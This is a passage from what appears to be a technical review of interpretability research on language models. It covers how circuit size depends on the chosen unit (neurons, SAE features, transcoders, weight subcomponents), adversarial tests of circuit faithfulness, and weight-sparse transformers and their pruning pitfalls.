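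A circuit for one sentence shows how misleading a test without an adversary can be. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. A search without an adversary found six subcomponents that gave "her" a probability of 0.895 on their own, higher than the full model's. When an adversary chose which of the other subcomponents to restore, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search with an adversary found a circuit of 150 subcomponents, but even with this circuit the probability fell to 0.443 under attack. The paper argues that the same problem probably affects much of the work on finding circuits, because few studies test their circuits this way.

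Even this small circuit contains a unit that looks polysemantic. One of its six subcomponents responds to female names and text about women, but also to a range of other contexts, perhaps scientific ones.

### Distributed functions and attention superposition

The previous-token result doesn't contradict Luger and colleagues, who have no confirmed example of attention superposition in a real language model. A function is distributed if several heads share it, but attention superposition also requires the layer to spread more functions across a set of heads than there are heads in the set. The Goodfire team uses the term only for that case and doesn't claim to have found an example.

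Luger and colleagues say they would be convinced by a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but becomes clear when a few heads are examined together. They would also be convinced by a function hidden in the weak activity of many heads, each of which appears to do something else when strongly active. Previous-token attention fits neither description because it is visible in head 1 alone. For the same reason, they exclude a group of heads that jointly compute where a line should break, since each of those heads makes sense by itself.

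Jermyn and colleagues' earlier claim of "significant evidence" is also compatible with this. They compared how well two kinds of replacement fit a layer, and such a comparison can be evidence for superposition without providing a worked-out example. In the paper by He and colleagues, a unit counts as superposed whenever it comes from more than one head, so their figure of about a half estimates the share of units that are distributed across heads.

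Confirming superposition would require counting a layer's functions, and the count depends on what is treated as one function. The Goodfire team describes three attention behaviours in a layer with six heads, which is too few to require superposition. The same layer has 15 live query subcomponents and 48 live key subcomponents. If each interacting pair counted as a function, there could easily be more functions than heads. But counting rank-one pieces this way would also split a single induction rule into many functions, and Luger and colleagues make this objection to Lorsa.

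## How the choice of unit changes the measured size of a circuit

The size of a circuit depends on what counts as a unit. Researchers still use size to compare kinds of unit, because if two circuits do a task equally well, the smaller one leaves less to explain. The figures that for some time seemed to rule out neurons were measured on coordinates that are not neurons in the sense used here.

### The earlier comparison of neurons and features

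Marks and colleagues looked for subject-verb agreement circuits in Pythia-70M twice, once with SAE features as the units and once with what they call neurons. Fewer than 100 feature nodes accounted for most of the model's preference for the right verb form, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half of it. Removing only a few feature nodes made the model unable to do the task, whereas hundreds of neurons had to be removed for the same effect. Crowdworkers also rated the features as significantly easier to interpret.

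This count favors the feature circuits, because each of their error nodes is a whole vector but counts as one node. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that an error node can't be fairly compared with a neuron.

This comparison used coordinates of attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream as its neurons, and excluded the hidden activations of the MLP blocks.

### Hidden activations and MLP outputs

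Arora and colleagues included them in a new comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, using the same four kinds of sentence as Marks and colleagues. For each kind, they ranked the units on 300 pairs of sentences, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject, and tested the resulting circuits on 40 other pairs. Each circuit consisted of the k highest-scoring units. They mean-ablated all other units of the same type and measured faithfulness for many values of k, using the difference between the logits of the two verb forms as the metric.

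With the same ranking method as in the earlier study, circuits of hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features.

Hidden activations and outputs describe the same MLP block at two points. In Llama, the block computes

h = SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x)

m = W_down h

where x is the input, SiLU is a smooth nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate separately, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The entries of h are the neurons and the entries of m are the outputs.

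Suppose the choice between "has" and "have" depended on a single neuron. A circuit of hidden activations would need one unit. The neuron adds a multiple of its output vector w to m, and w is generally nonzero in all 4,096 coordinates. If those values were all the same size and a later layer read along w, keeping k coordinates would preserve k/4,096 of the signal, so a circuit of outputs would need 2,048 units to preserve half of it. Real output vectors are less even, so fewer coordinates would be enough, but still far more than one.

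The size of a circuit of outputs also depends on the choice of basis. The outputs are measured in coordinates of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, so rotating the stream could change how many coordinates a task needs without changing what the model computes. Circuits of neurons don't have this problem because neurons form a privileged basis.

A privileged basis can encourage computations to align with neurons during training, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. Arora and colleagues hypothesize that the privileged basis explains why their circuits were smaller, and their analysis of the scores fits this hypothesis. The scores of hidden activations varied more than those of other coordinates and included more extreme values, so a small number of activations could capture much of the total effect. High-scoring neurons also appeared throughout the model's layers, while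 high-scoring MLP outputs were mostly in the last two.

### How the ranking affects the count

A poor ranking makes a circuit look larger than it has to be, because units that the task doesn't need rank near the top. The size a search returns is therefore only an upper bound on the size of the smallest circuit that would work.

Both studies began with integrated gradients. If a unit has activation a on the original sentence and a′ on the counterfactual one, and m now stands for the task metric, its score is

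IG score = (a − a′) · (1/n) Σᵢ ∂m/∂a, with the slope taken at a′ + (i/n)(a − a′)

Arora and colleagues used n = 10, which requires ten backward passes and still gives only an estimate of the average slope. They then switched to relevance patching (RelP), which requires one:

RelP score = (a − a′) · ∂m_rep/∂a

Here m_rep is the metric computed by a replacement model. This model gives the same output as the original on the current sentence, but its backward pass holds the attention weights and normalisation factors constant, as in attribution graphs.

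RelP handles SiLU similarly. It writes SiLU as x · σ(x), where σ(x) lies between 0 and 1, and treats σ(x) as a constant. SiLU reaches its minimum of −0.28 at x = −1.28, where its slope is zero, so a method that used only this slope would attribute no effect to x. RelP instead multiplies x by σ(−1.28) = 0.22, which gives −0.28, the whole output. Integrated gradients would give the same result if it averaged the slope over enough points between 0 and −1.28, because the average slope between two points is the change in output divided by the change in x.

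The product in the formula for h needs another correction. If the factors are 3 and 2, their product is 6. Multiplying each factor by its slope gives 6 for both, so the two scores add up to 12. RelP halves each score, which brings the total back to 6. Without this step, a path's score would double each time the path passed through an MLP block.

These approximations affect which units the researcher selects but not the reported faithfulness, because Arora and colleagues ran every finished circuit in the original model. But like attribution graphs, RelP doesn't count a neuron's effect on where a later head attends.

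With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. This closed the remaining gap with SAEs trained on MLP outputs; RelP improved the SAE circuits only slightly. Part of the neurons' apparent disadvantage relative to features had come from how they were ranked rather than from the model itself.

RelP is not clearly better for every kind of unit. On Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, where the units are heads and whole MLP blocks, Arora and colleagues measured how far faithfulness was from 1, averaged over circuits of many sizes. For Llama 3.1, the average over five tasks was 0.08 for both RelP and the plain straight-line estimate, and 0.10 for the best version of integrated gradients.

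### What the 200 neurons cover

Hidden activations kept their advantage over outputs even without matched pairs of sentences. When Arora and colleagues ranked units from single sentences, by comparing each activation with zero, they again needed considerably smaller circuits with hidden activations than with the alternatives. The result also held when they replaced the ablated activations with zeros instead of means.

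In Gemma 2 2B, the circuits of hidden activations were again about 100 times smaller than those of outputs. Gemma 2 9B showed the same pattern. Neurons in both models were competitive with SAE features, though the paper's claim that they "approach SAE-based performance" is weaker than its claim for Llama. In Gemma 2 2B, using an SAE with about four times as many latents made little difference to the size of the feature circuits.

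All of this evidence about size concerns one grammatical choice. The model also needs more than the 200 neurons to make that choice, because the test ablates only MLP neurons and leaves the attention heads running. As in the tests of edge circuits with corrupted prompts, the circuit has to supply only what differs between the sentences, which here is whether the subject is singular or plural. A circuit for producing the whole sentence would presumably be much larger.

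The SAE features in this comparison may also have been poor. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests SAEs and transcoders on a model whose true features are known, because its MLP blocks build every output from a few of 8,192 fixed vectors. An SAE trained on these outputs could in principle recover the vectors exactly, but the SAEs scored only 0.365 to 0.469 on a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match. Transcoders did better on every measure in every setting. Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAEs, so their result doesn't show that neurons would match transcoder features.

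### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues studied how a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, a task that Anthropic researchers had earlier traced with cross-layer transcoder features. To answer "Austin", a model has to get from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to its capital.

They used a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions and attributed the sum of its five highest logits to its neurons. They kept the 257 neurons whose scores were at least 0.5% of this sum. From these, they picked 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions, which another language model had written earlier, and sorted them into six groups. One group appeared to represent Texas, another the idea of a capital, and another the instruction to say "Austin". The groups matched those the Anthropic researchers had found in a different model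 with different units.

To test the groups, they multiplied the activations in each by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted their labels. For example, when they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capital of another state. Scaling the sixth group, labelled "state", did not change the top answer.

Changing a single neuron in layer 23 could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas", for most of a set of 50 questions about state capitals. The neuron's description was the word "is" in statements about state capitals.

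This circuit could reasonably be described as having 257 neurons or 23. The smaller set is easier to explain, partly because a person chose its neurons for their clear descriptions. Steering shows only that these neurons can change the answer, and they may still need many others to produce it. Arora and colleagues also removed 12 neurons from their circuits by hand, and acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

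### Counting conventions

Reporting a share of the units instead of their number can greatly change a comparison. In the study by Marks and colleagues, 1,500 neurons are 15 times as many as 100 features. But each SAE has 64 times as many features as the activation has coordinates, so the features' share is about 960 times smaller than the neurons' share. Both ratios are correct, but a reader who sees only "0.1% of the units" can't tell how many units there are to understand.

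The total used to calculate a percentage can also be ambiguous. In the small model that *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* decomposes, 205 subcomponents at a typical token are 2.1% of those in use but 0.5% of those available to the method. Making more subcomponents available would lower the second percentage without changing the explanation.

Li and Subramani found task circuits in Gemma 2 2B that contained on average 226 SAE features or 2,242 neurons. For most tasks, removing either set did about the same damage. Much of the tenfold difference in size may come from the rule for choosing units, so the result may not contradict the finding that neuron circuits are as small as feature circuits. For each example, Li and Subramani kept 10% of all 239,616 neurons (about 24,000), but only 10% of the features whose activation differed between the two inputs (roughly 1,100 to 3,100). The features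 also came from the residual stream, which carries the output of attention as well as MLP blocks, so a single feature could hold information that no single neuron writes.

The measured size also depends on whether the circuit is defined for one example or for the whole task. In the earlier illustration with the circuits {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4} and {1, 2, 5}, the size could be three (the units each example uses), two (the units that recur in at least half the examples) or five (the units that appear in any example). The choice matters most for neurons, since few of them recur from one example to the next. When Li and Subramani required a neuron to appear in 75% of examples instead of 50%, the neuron circuits shrank by a factor of five to ten. Arora and colleagues avoided this problem in the agreement task by averaging the scores over all the training sentences before making the list. This works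 well when every sentence involves the same distinction, but it could miss neurons that matter only for particular words.

Counting a neuron separately at each token position can inflate the size of a circuit. Arora and colleagues count this way, so their "about 200 neurons" may be fewer than 200 different neurons. In their circuit for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", one neuron in layer 19 is listed for the subject, the preposition and the last noun, so it counts three times instead of the one time it would count if position were ignored. Li and Subramani sum the scores over positions, so their counts are not directly comparable with those of Arora and colleagues.

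Error terms also affect the comparison between neurons and learned features in Llama. Arora and colleagues included an SAE's error in the circuit as a single node whenever its score was high enough, although the error has 4,096 coordinates. Neuron circuits have no error terms because the neurons reproduce the MLP block exactly.

A circuit can have few nodes but many connections. Arora and colleagues also looked for edges among the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores, which allow up to about 500,000 connections. They needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness above 80%. The paper describes these as 10% of the candidates, although they would be 20% of its own upper limit of 500,000. Either way, explaining how the neurons work together would involve far more than the figure of 200 suggests. Edges can also be counted as individual weights. By that count, circuits in models trained to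 have mostly zero weights are about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models.

### Transcoders and weight subcomponents under three counts

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* compares its weight subcomponents with transcoder features. Both can replace the MLP blocks of the same four-layer model, so the natural question is how many active units each needs to predict text equally well. But a subcomponent belongs to only one of the two weight matrices in an MLP block, while an ordinary transcoder feature stands in for part of a whole block, and a cross-layer transcoder feature can write to several blocks.

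The paper therefore counts in three ways:

- active units per module, where a module is one weight matrix for the subcomponents and one encoder for the transcoders
- active units needed to reconstruct the output of one MLP block
- the total number of parameters in the active units

The choice of unit could change a circuit's measured size considerably. Suppose a model's residual stream has 768 dimensions and each MLP block has 3,072 neurons. A subcomponent of either MLP matrix then has 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 parameters. An ordinary transcoder feature reads along one direction of the residual stream and writes along another, so it has 2 × 768 = 1,536 parameters, ignoring constants. If one block needs ten transcoder features, or five subcomponents in each of its two matrices, the count is ten units either way, but the transcoder features have 15,360 parameters in total and the subcomponents have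 38,400.

| Count | Transcoder | Subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| Units per module | 10 | 5 |
| Units per MLP block | 10 | 10 |
| Active parameters | 15,360 | 38,400 |

The subcomponents win on the first count, tie on the second and lose on the third, although nothing about the two explanations has changed.

In the real comparison, the subcomponents did better with all three ways of counting, so the choice of count does not explain their advantage. At a given number of active units or parameters, replacing the MLP blocks with subcomponents increased the prediction error less than replacing them with either kind of transcoder.

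The training objective was a more serious problem. The transcoders were trained to reproduce each layer's activations, while the subcomponents were trained to reproduce the model's final predictions, which is much closer to what the comparison measured. When the team trained and tested the methods on a range of matched objectives, the subcomponents no longer did better in every case. They did hold up better than the transcoders when the test objective differed from the training objective. This is useful, but it doesn't show that weight subcomponents give the shortest description of a model.

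### A smaller share can be a longer description

One way to compare lists of different units is to ask how much information it takes to say which ones are in the circuit. If a model has n units and the circuit contains k of them, the number of possible lists is "n choose k". Telling them apart takes

bits = log₂ (n choose k) = log₂ [ n! / ( k! (n − k)! ) ]

Gemma 2 2B has 234 components and 239,616 neurons. Ten per cent of these is 23 components (Li and Subramani round up to 24) or about 24,000 neurons. The table applies the formula to several circuits in this model. The 200-neuron circuit is an illustration whose size is taken from the result for agreement in Llama, not measured on Gemma.

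| Circuit | Share of all units | Bits needed to name it |
|---|---|---|
| 23 of 234 components | 9.8% | about 105 |
| 200 of 239,616 neurons (illustrative) | 0.08% | about 2,330 |
| 226 of 425,984 SAE features | 0.05% | about 2,780 |
| 2,242 of 239,616 neurons | 0.9% | about 18,300 |
| 23,962 of 239,616 neurons | 10% | about 112,400 |

As a share of the available units, the illustrative neuron circuit is more than 100 times smaller than the component circuit, yet it takes about 22 times as many bits to specify, because it has more entries and each must be picked from a much larger set. The feature circuit has a tenth as many units as the measured neuron circuit, but its description is only six to seven times shorter.

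The component circuit is a short list, but most of its complexity is inside its units and still has to be explained. Each MLP block in Gemma 2 2B contains 9,216 neurons. If all 23 components were MLP blocks, the circuit would include only 10% of the model's components but 88% of its neurons. One of Li and Subramani's methods came close to this, selecting almost only MLP blocks in the Gemma models.

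The formula also leaves out the information needed to define the units themselves. A neuron is part of the model, so its index is enough to identify it. An SAE feature comes from a separate dictionary, which in this case stores the direction each feature writes along as 2,304 numbers. Including the dictionary would add a very large fixed amount to the size of the first feature circuit, though one dictionary can serve many circuits. No single count shows which description is simplest, so a claim about size needs to state the unit, the total and what the list leaves out.

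### Small circuits of polysemantic neurons

The size of a circuit measures how many units a task needs, but whether those units are monosemantic depends on how many other jobs they have. In the invented layer with six features and four neurons, the circuit for feature A contained only two neurons, but each of them also served two other features. A large circuit can consist of monosemantic units, as when each of nine heads carried a ninth of a country's name and did nothing else.

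The agreement circuits in Llama contain neurons that seem to have more than one role. Llama's MLP blocks compute each neuron's activation by multiplying two numbers, so the activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Arora and colleagues describe the two cases separately. The layer 19 neuron that appears at three positions is negative on English plural subjects such as "they". It is positive, less cleanly, on Spanish and Portuguese plural verb forms meaning "to be able to". Both descriptions involve plurals, so one could argue that the neuron has a single role.

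Some of the other neurons are harder to explain. One neuron in layer 30 is positive on the English pronoun "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns, including the word for "person". According to the automatic descriptions, a neuron in layer 31 responds in one direction to "there" and "here" and in the other to the letter G in connection with train stations. These descriptions may be wrong or incomplete, but they look much like the polysemantic neurons that researchers have found on ordinary text. Each of these neurons is counted once in the circuit's size, whatever else it does.

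Arora and colleagues show that neurons can form small, faithful circuits, which removes one of the main reasons for preferring SAE features. Their test measures only how well the model chooses a verb form, so it can't show that the neurons do nothing else. The specificity gap that Li and Subramani measured is more relevant here because it compares damage across tasks. But a neuron that matters for only one of their six tasks could still have another role in text that those tasks don't cover.

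## Models trained with mostly zero weights

Almost all the language models discussed so far learned only to predict text, and nothing in their training discouraged a unit from serving several functions. Nearly every weight in them is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to almost every coordinate of the residual stream. If these dense connections cause functions to share units, forcing most of the weights to zero during training should separate the functions. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They reasoned that a neuron with only a few connections can't spread a concept over many coordinates, and that a model with few connections doesn't have enough of them to use more neurons for a concept than it needs.

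An older approach changed the neurons' activation function instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that this made more neurons monosemantic but displaced the superposition, which persisted via the layer normalisation.

### How the weights become sparse

The models resemble GPT-2 but are trained on Python code, and most have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 coordinates. After each training step, Gao and colleagues keep the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if a later step makes it large enough. The matrices start dense, and the number of nonzero weights falls gradually, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remains. A milder limit on activations keeps about one in four nonzero.

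Sparse weights also make the individual coordinates of the residual stream reasonable units. An ordinary residual stream has no privileged basis, but rotating the stream of a weight-sparse model would fill its matrices with nonzero numbers. Gao and colleagues call these coordinates channels, and the channels inside an attention head are reasonable units for the same reason. A node in their circuits is a single neuron, a single query, key or value channel of a head, or a single read from or write to a residual channel. An edge is one nonzero weight. A neuron that reads from one channel and writes to another therefore gives three nodes (the read, the neuron and the write) and two edges.

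Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of Python code. In one task, it closes a string with either a single or a double quote. In another, it has to keep track of whether a variable holds a set or a string.

To find a circuit, the researchers give each node a mask that stays on or off across all prompts and tokens. They train the masks to reduce both the task loss and the number of nodes, until the circuit reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. A node that is off is fixed at its mean activation over the whole training text. This is a harder test than replacing activations with those from a matched prompt. In the variable task, both prompts of a pair use the same variable name, so a matched-prompt test would miss the part of the circuit that copies the name.

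### Sixteen times fewer edges

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted ordinary code equally well. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. The circuits could do the tasks on their own, and deleting their nodes from the otherwise intact model severely damaged performance.

Some of the factor of 16 probably comes from counting edges. The pruning removes nodes and keeps every nonzero weight between those that remain. If five neurons read from ten channels, a dense circuit has 50 edges, however small the weights, while a sparse circuit with the same nodes might have eight. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the comparison on small models trained on stories, but counted nodes. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks. On the third, only two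 of the three sparse models beat the dense one, and by a smaller margin. The advantage therefore remains when nodes are counted, but these results give no reason to expect it to be 16-fold everywhere.

The deletion test measures damage only to the circuit's own task. It shows that the model relies on a few units for that task, but not that it uses different units for unrelated tasks. Showing the latter would require something like the specificity gap that Li and Subramani measured in ordinary models.

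Making the model wider while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed improved its predictions and shrank its circuits. We would expect this if units serve several functions partly because there are too few of them, although each neuron in a wider model also has fewer connections.

### The circuit that closes a string

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to trace completely. Two neurons in the first MLP block respond to the opening quote. One is positive for either kind of quote, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single quote, so its sign indicates the kind of quote.

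An attention head in layer 10 then uses the detector as its key, k, and the type as its value, v. At the end of the string, the query q is a positive constant, so

attention score for position j = q · kⱼ

signal written at the end = Σⱼ Aⱼ · vⱼ

The score is high at the opening quote, so the head attends there and copies the quote type. A positive signal leads to a closing double quote, and a negative one to a single quote. To check that the query is constant, Gao and colleagues fixed its value on all the training text. Fixing the query raised the model's loss by less than a fifth as much as setting it to zero did.

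The attention units in this circuit are individual channels within a head, rather than the whole head. Most of these models have 16 channels per head, and the circuit uses one channel for the query and key and one for the value. The head's other channels could carry something else, although they would share its attention weights.

The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges connecting them to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. An ordinary neuron in a model of this width would have 4,096 by itself. Because there are so few edges, Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could understand this circuit without knowing the task beforehand. But the other 32 edges may be used on other kinds of code.

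### Counting brackets

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. A head in layer 2 attends about equally to all earlier tokens, so it averages an "open bracket" signal across them. A head in layer 4 then detects whether this average is high enough for a nested list.

This explanation predicts that the model will mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it does. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05, less than the 0.1 from one open bracket among 10. Unmatched brackets in an earlier comment can cause the opposite error. These are good tests because the inputs played no part in finding the circuit, and because Gao and colleagues ran the long-list test on the whole model.

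The bracket circuit is also much less isolated. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and parts left out of the simplified account add another 1,217. The circuit for a variable's type uses seven attention channels with 100 edges. Gao and colleagues chose all three circuits because they looked simple, but they doubt that anyone could easily trace these last two without data from the task.

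### The sharing that remains

Sparse training reduces polysemanticity but doesn't remove it. Only some nodes in the string circuit have a single meaning across the full training text. In circuits for more complex tasks, Gao and colleagues often found concepts spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models. A little superposition may be useful to a model, or the models may still be too narrow to avoid it.

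Simplifying a circuit by hand can hide the fact that its units also serve other purposes. For example, replacing the three Pythia neurons for "social security" with one of them at three times the strength might work on sentences about social security, but it would hide the other phrases that the neuron fires for. In the bracket circuit, layers 2 and 3 both write the list's depth to the same channel. Gao and colleagues deleted the contribution from layer 3 and scaled up the one from layer 2. This merger seems fairly safe. When they replaced the layer 3 signal with a scaled copy of the layer 2 signal on all the training text, the loss rose by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 when they removed the layer 3 signal without replacing it.

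Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single MLP weights without choosing a task. They set a weight to zero, found the places in the text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They then restored the weight only where the rule held, and separately only where it did not. Recovery is the share of the lost performance that returns in the first case, and inverse is the share that returns in the second:

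score = min( recovery, 1 − inverse )

A weight passes if its rule applies to at most half the tokens and reliably scores at least 0.75 on new text.

| Model | Nonzero weights that pass |
|---|---|
| Sparse, Python (Gao and colleagues) | 15% |
| Sparse, stories (Drori) | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories (Drori) | 1.5% |
| Dense, varied text (Pythia-70M) | 0.4% |

The two story models are the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. Sparsity clearly helps, but most of the remaining weights still have no adequate short description. Some may have a single role that the language model failed to describe. The low figures for dense models are weak evidence about their neurons, because a single weight in a dense model connects a neuron to a residual coordinate that nobody expects to be meaningful.

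### Pruning can find a circuit the model doesn't use

Drori's main concern is that a small circuit can do a task in a way the original model does not. To test this, he pruned a model on a nonsense task in which the circuit had to produce "is" after "when leo went to the woods," and "when" after the same words about a girl. About 30 nodes were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she". Pruning had evidently built a new mechanism from parts of the model.

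The sensible circuits had problems too. In one, the original head attended strongly to the person's name, but the pruned head attended equally to every token and still worked, because the remaining value channels were nearly inactive except on names. Some nodes also changed their meaning. One was active on male names in the full model, but in the circuit it was active on female names, with the opposite sign.

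Drori then pruned a model 100 times on sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", which should continue with "him". The two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could predict the pronoun from either name. Many circuits used the wrong name and failed when both people had the same gender, whereas the full model got 81% of those sentences right.

Normalisation explains part of this. Deleting nodes shrinks the residual vector, and the final normalisation step scales it back up, so a weak signal from a few remaining nodes becomes strong. Holding the scaling at its original values made the circuits much larger but didn't reliably make them generalise better.

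These results don't transfer directly to the OpenAI circuits. Drori's models had two layers, and he replaced deleted nodes with zeros, which gave smaller circuits than means did. He says means might have been more faithful, though they required about 100 nodes for choosing a pronoun. He blames the pruning, not sparse training. But the 16-fold figure also depends on pruning, and Drori suggests checking whether it holds with a more faithful method. A commenter on his post recommends letting an adversary choose which discarded nodes to restore, as in adversarial parameter decomposition, and suspects that recent circuits of ordinary neurons have the same weakness.

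### The cost, and bridges to dense models

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and they lose most of that speed when the blocks are full of scattered zeros. Gao and colleagues also did not manage to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and they don't expect anyone to build a leading model this way. In a short post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao writes that having to train a new model is a downside, but the team accepts it because the circuits are so clean.

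A model trained to have separate circuits shows that such circuits are possible, but ordinary models may work differently. Gao and colleagues found some evidence that the two kinds of model are similar. Sparse and dense models predict the same tokens poorly, to about the same extent as two dense models with different random starts, and long nested lists cause errors in both sparse models and dense models of similar ability. But some tokens can be hard for any model to predict, and two different mechanisms can fail on the same input.

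Gao and colleagues try to connect the two kinds of model directly, using *bridges*. They train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with a pair of maps before every attention and MLP block. One map turns the dense model's activations into sparse ones, and the other turns them back. Training rewards both accurate translation and good predictions in runs that start in one model and switch to the other partway through.

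They tested the bridges on two tasks with four-layer models. In the sparse model, they picked a channel that recorded the type of quote, worked out the change that would turn a double quote into a single one, and translated that change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of a single quote rose steeply. A similar change meant to make "return True" look like "while True" had a weaker effect. The experiment shows that the dense model uses information along the translated directions, but not that it computes this information by the same steps as the sparse model. Two hand-picked channels are also a small sample.

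Researchers might instead find the sparse circuits already inside a dense model. Work on the Transformer Circuits Thread discusses *interference weights*, which are useless or harmful connections between features that exist only because the features share a small space. Removing these weights could in principle leave a sparse model with the real circuits, but researchers first have to identify which weights are interference.

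### Sparsity added after training

Starting from a trained model takes much less compute than training from scratch. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, made attention sparse in GPT-2 and OLMo-7B. They gave every link from one token to another a gate that is open or closed, then trained the model to close as many gates as possible while keeping its loss close to the original. In GPT-2, only 0.22% of the links stayed open, and the loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. In OLMo-7B, 0.44% stayed open, and the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29.

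On a prompt that required copying a string of letters, 9 heads now accounted for 90% of GPT-2's preference for the right answer, down from 61. Across the tasks and both models, circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. Attribution graphs also became simpler, with 3.4 times fewer heads on average accounting for most of the connection between two features.

This is the most direct evidence that heads can share less work while the model predicts almost as well. But it concerns only how many heads each task needs. The weights stay dense, and sending information through fewer heads could give each of them more functions. Draye and colleagues didn't test whether each remaining head had a single function.

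Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, make the weights sparse instead. They point out that a separately trained sparse model may differ from the model one wants to explain, so they approximate each existing matrix W by a product of two sparse ones:

W ≈ A B

Each unit is a column of A with the matching row of B, so it reads from a few coordinates and writes to a few others. Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small this way gave a loss of 3.90. Further training of the nonzero values lowered the loss to 3.44. A sparse model with the same number of nonzero weights, trained from scratch on more than 100 times as much text, reached 3.45.

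The two models had circuits of broadly similar size on the greater-than and pronoun tasks. On IOI and a documentation task, deleting the circuit from the model trained from scratch did almost no damage, while the factorised model's circuits were still necessary. This is a weak test of the OpenAI method because the comparison model kept about a third of its weights, rather than one in 1,000, and had no limit on its activations.

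The objection also partly applies to the factorised model. Its further training rewarded predicting text, not reproducing GPT-2's outputs, so its mechanisms may have drifted from GPT-2's. Yan and colleagues also found that some of their units interact, and they warn against assuming that each unit is independent or monosemantic.
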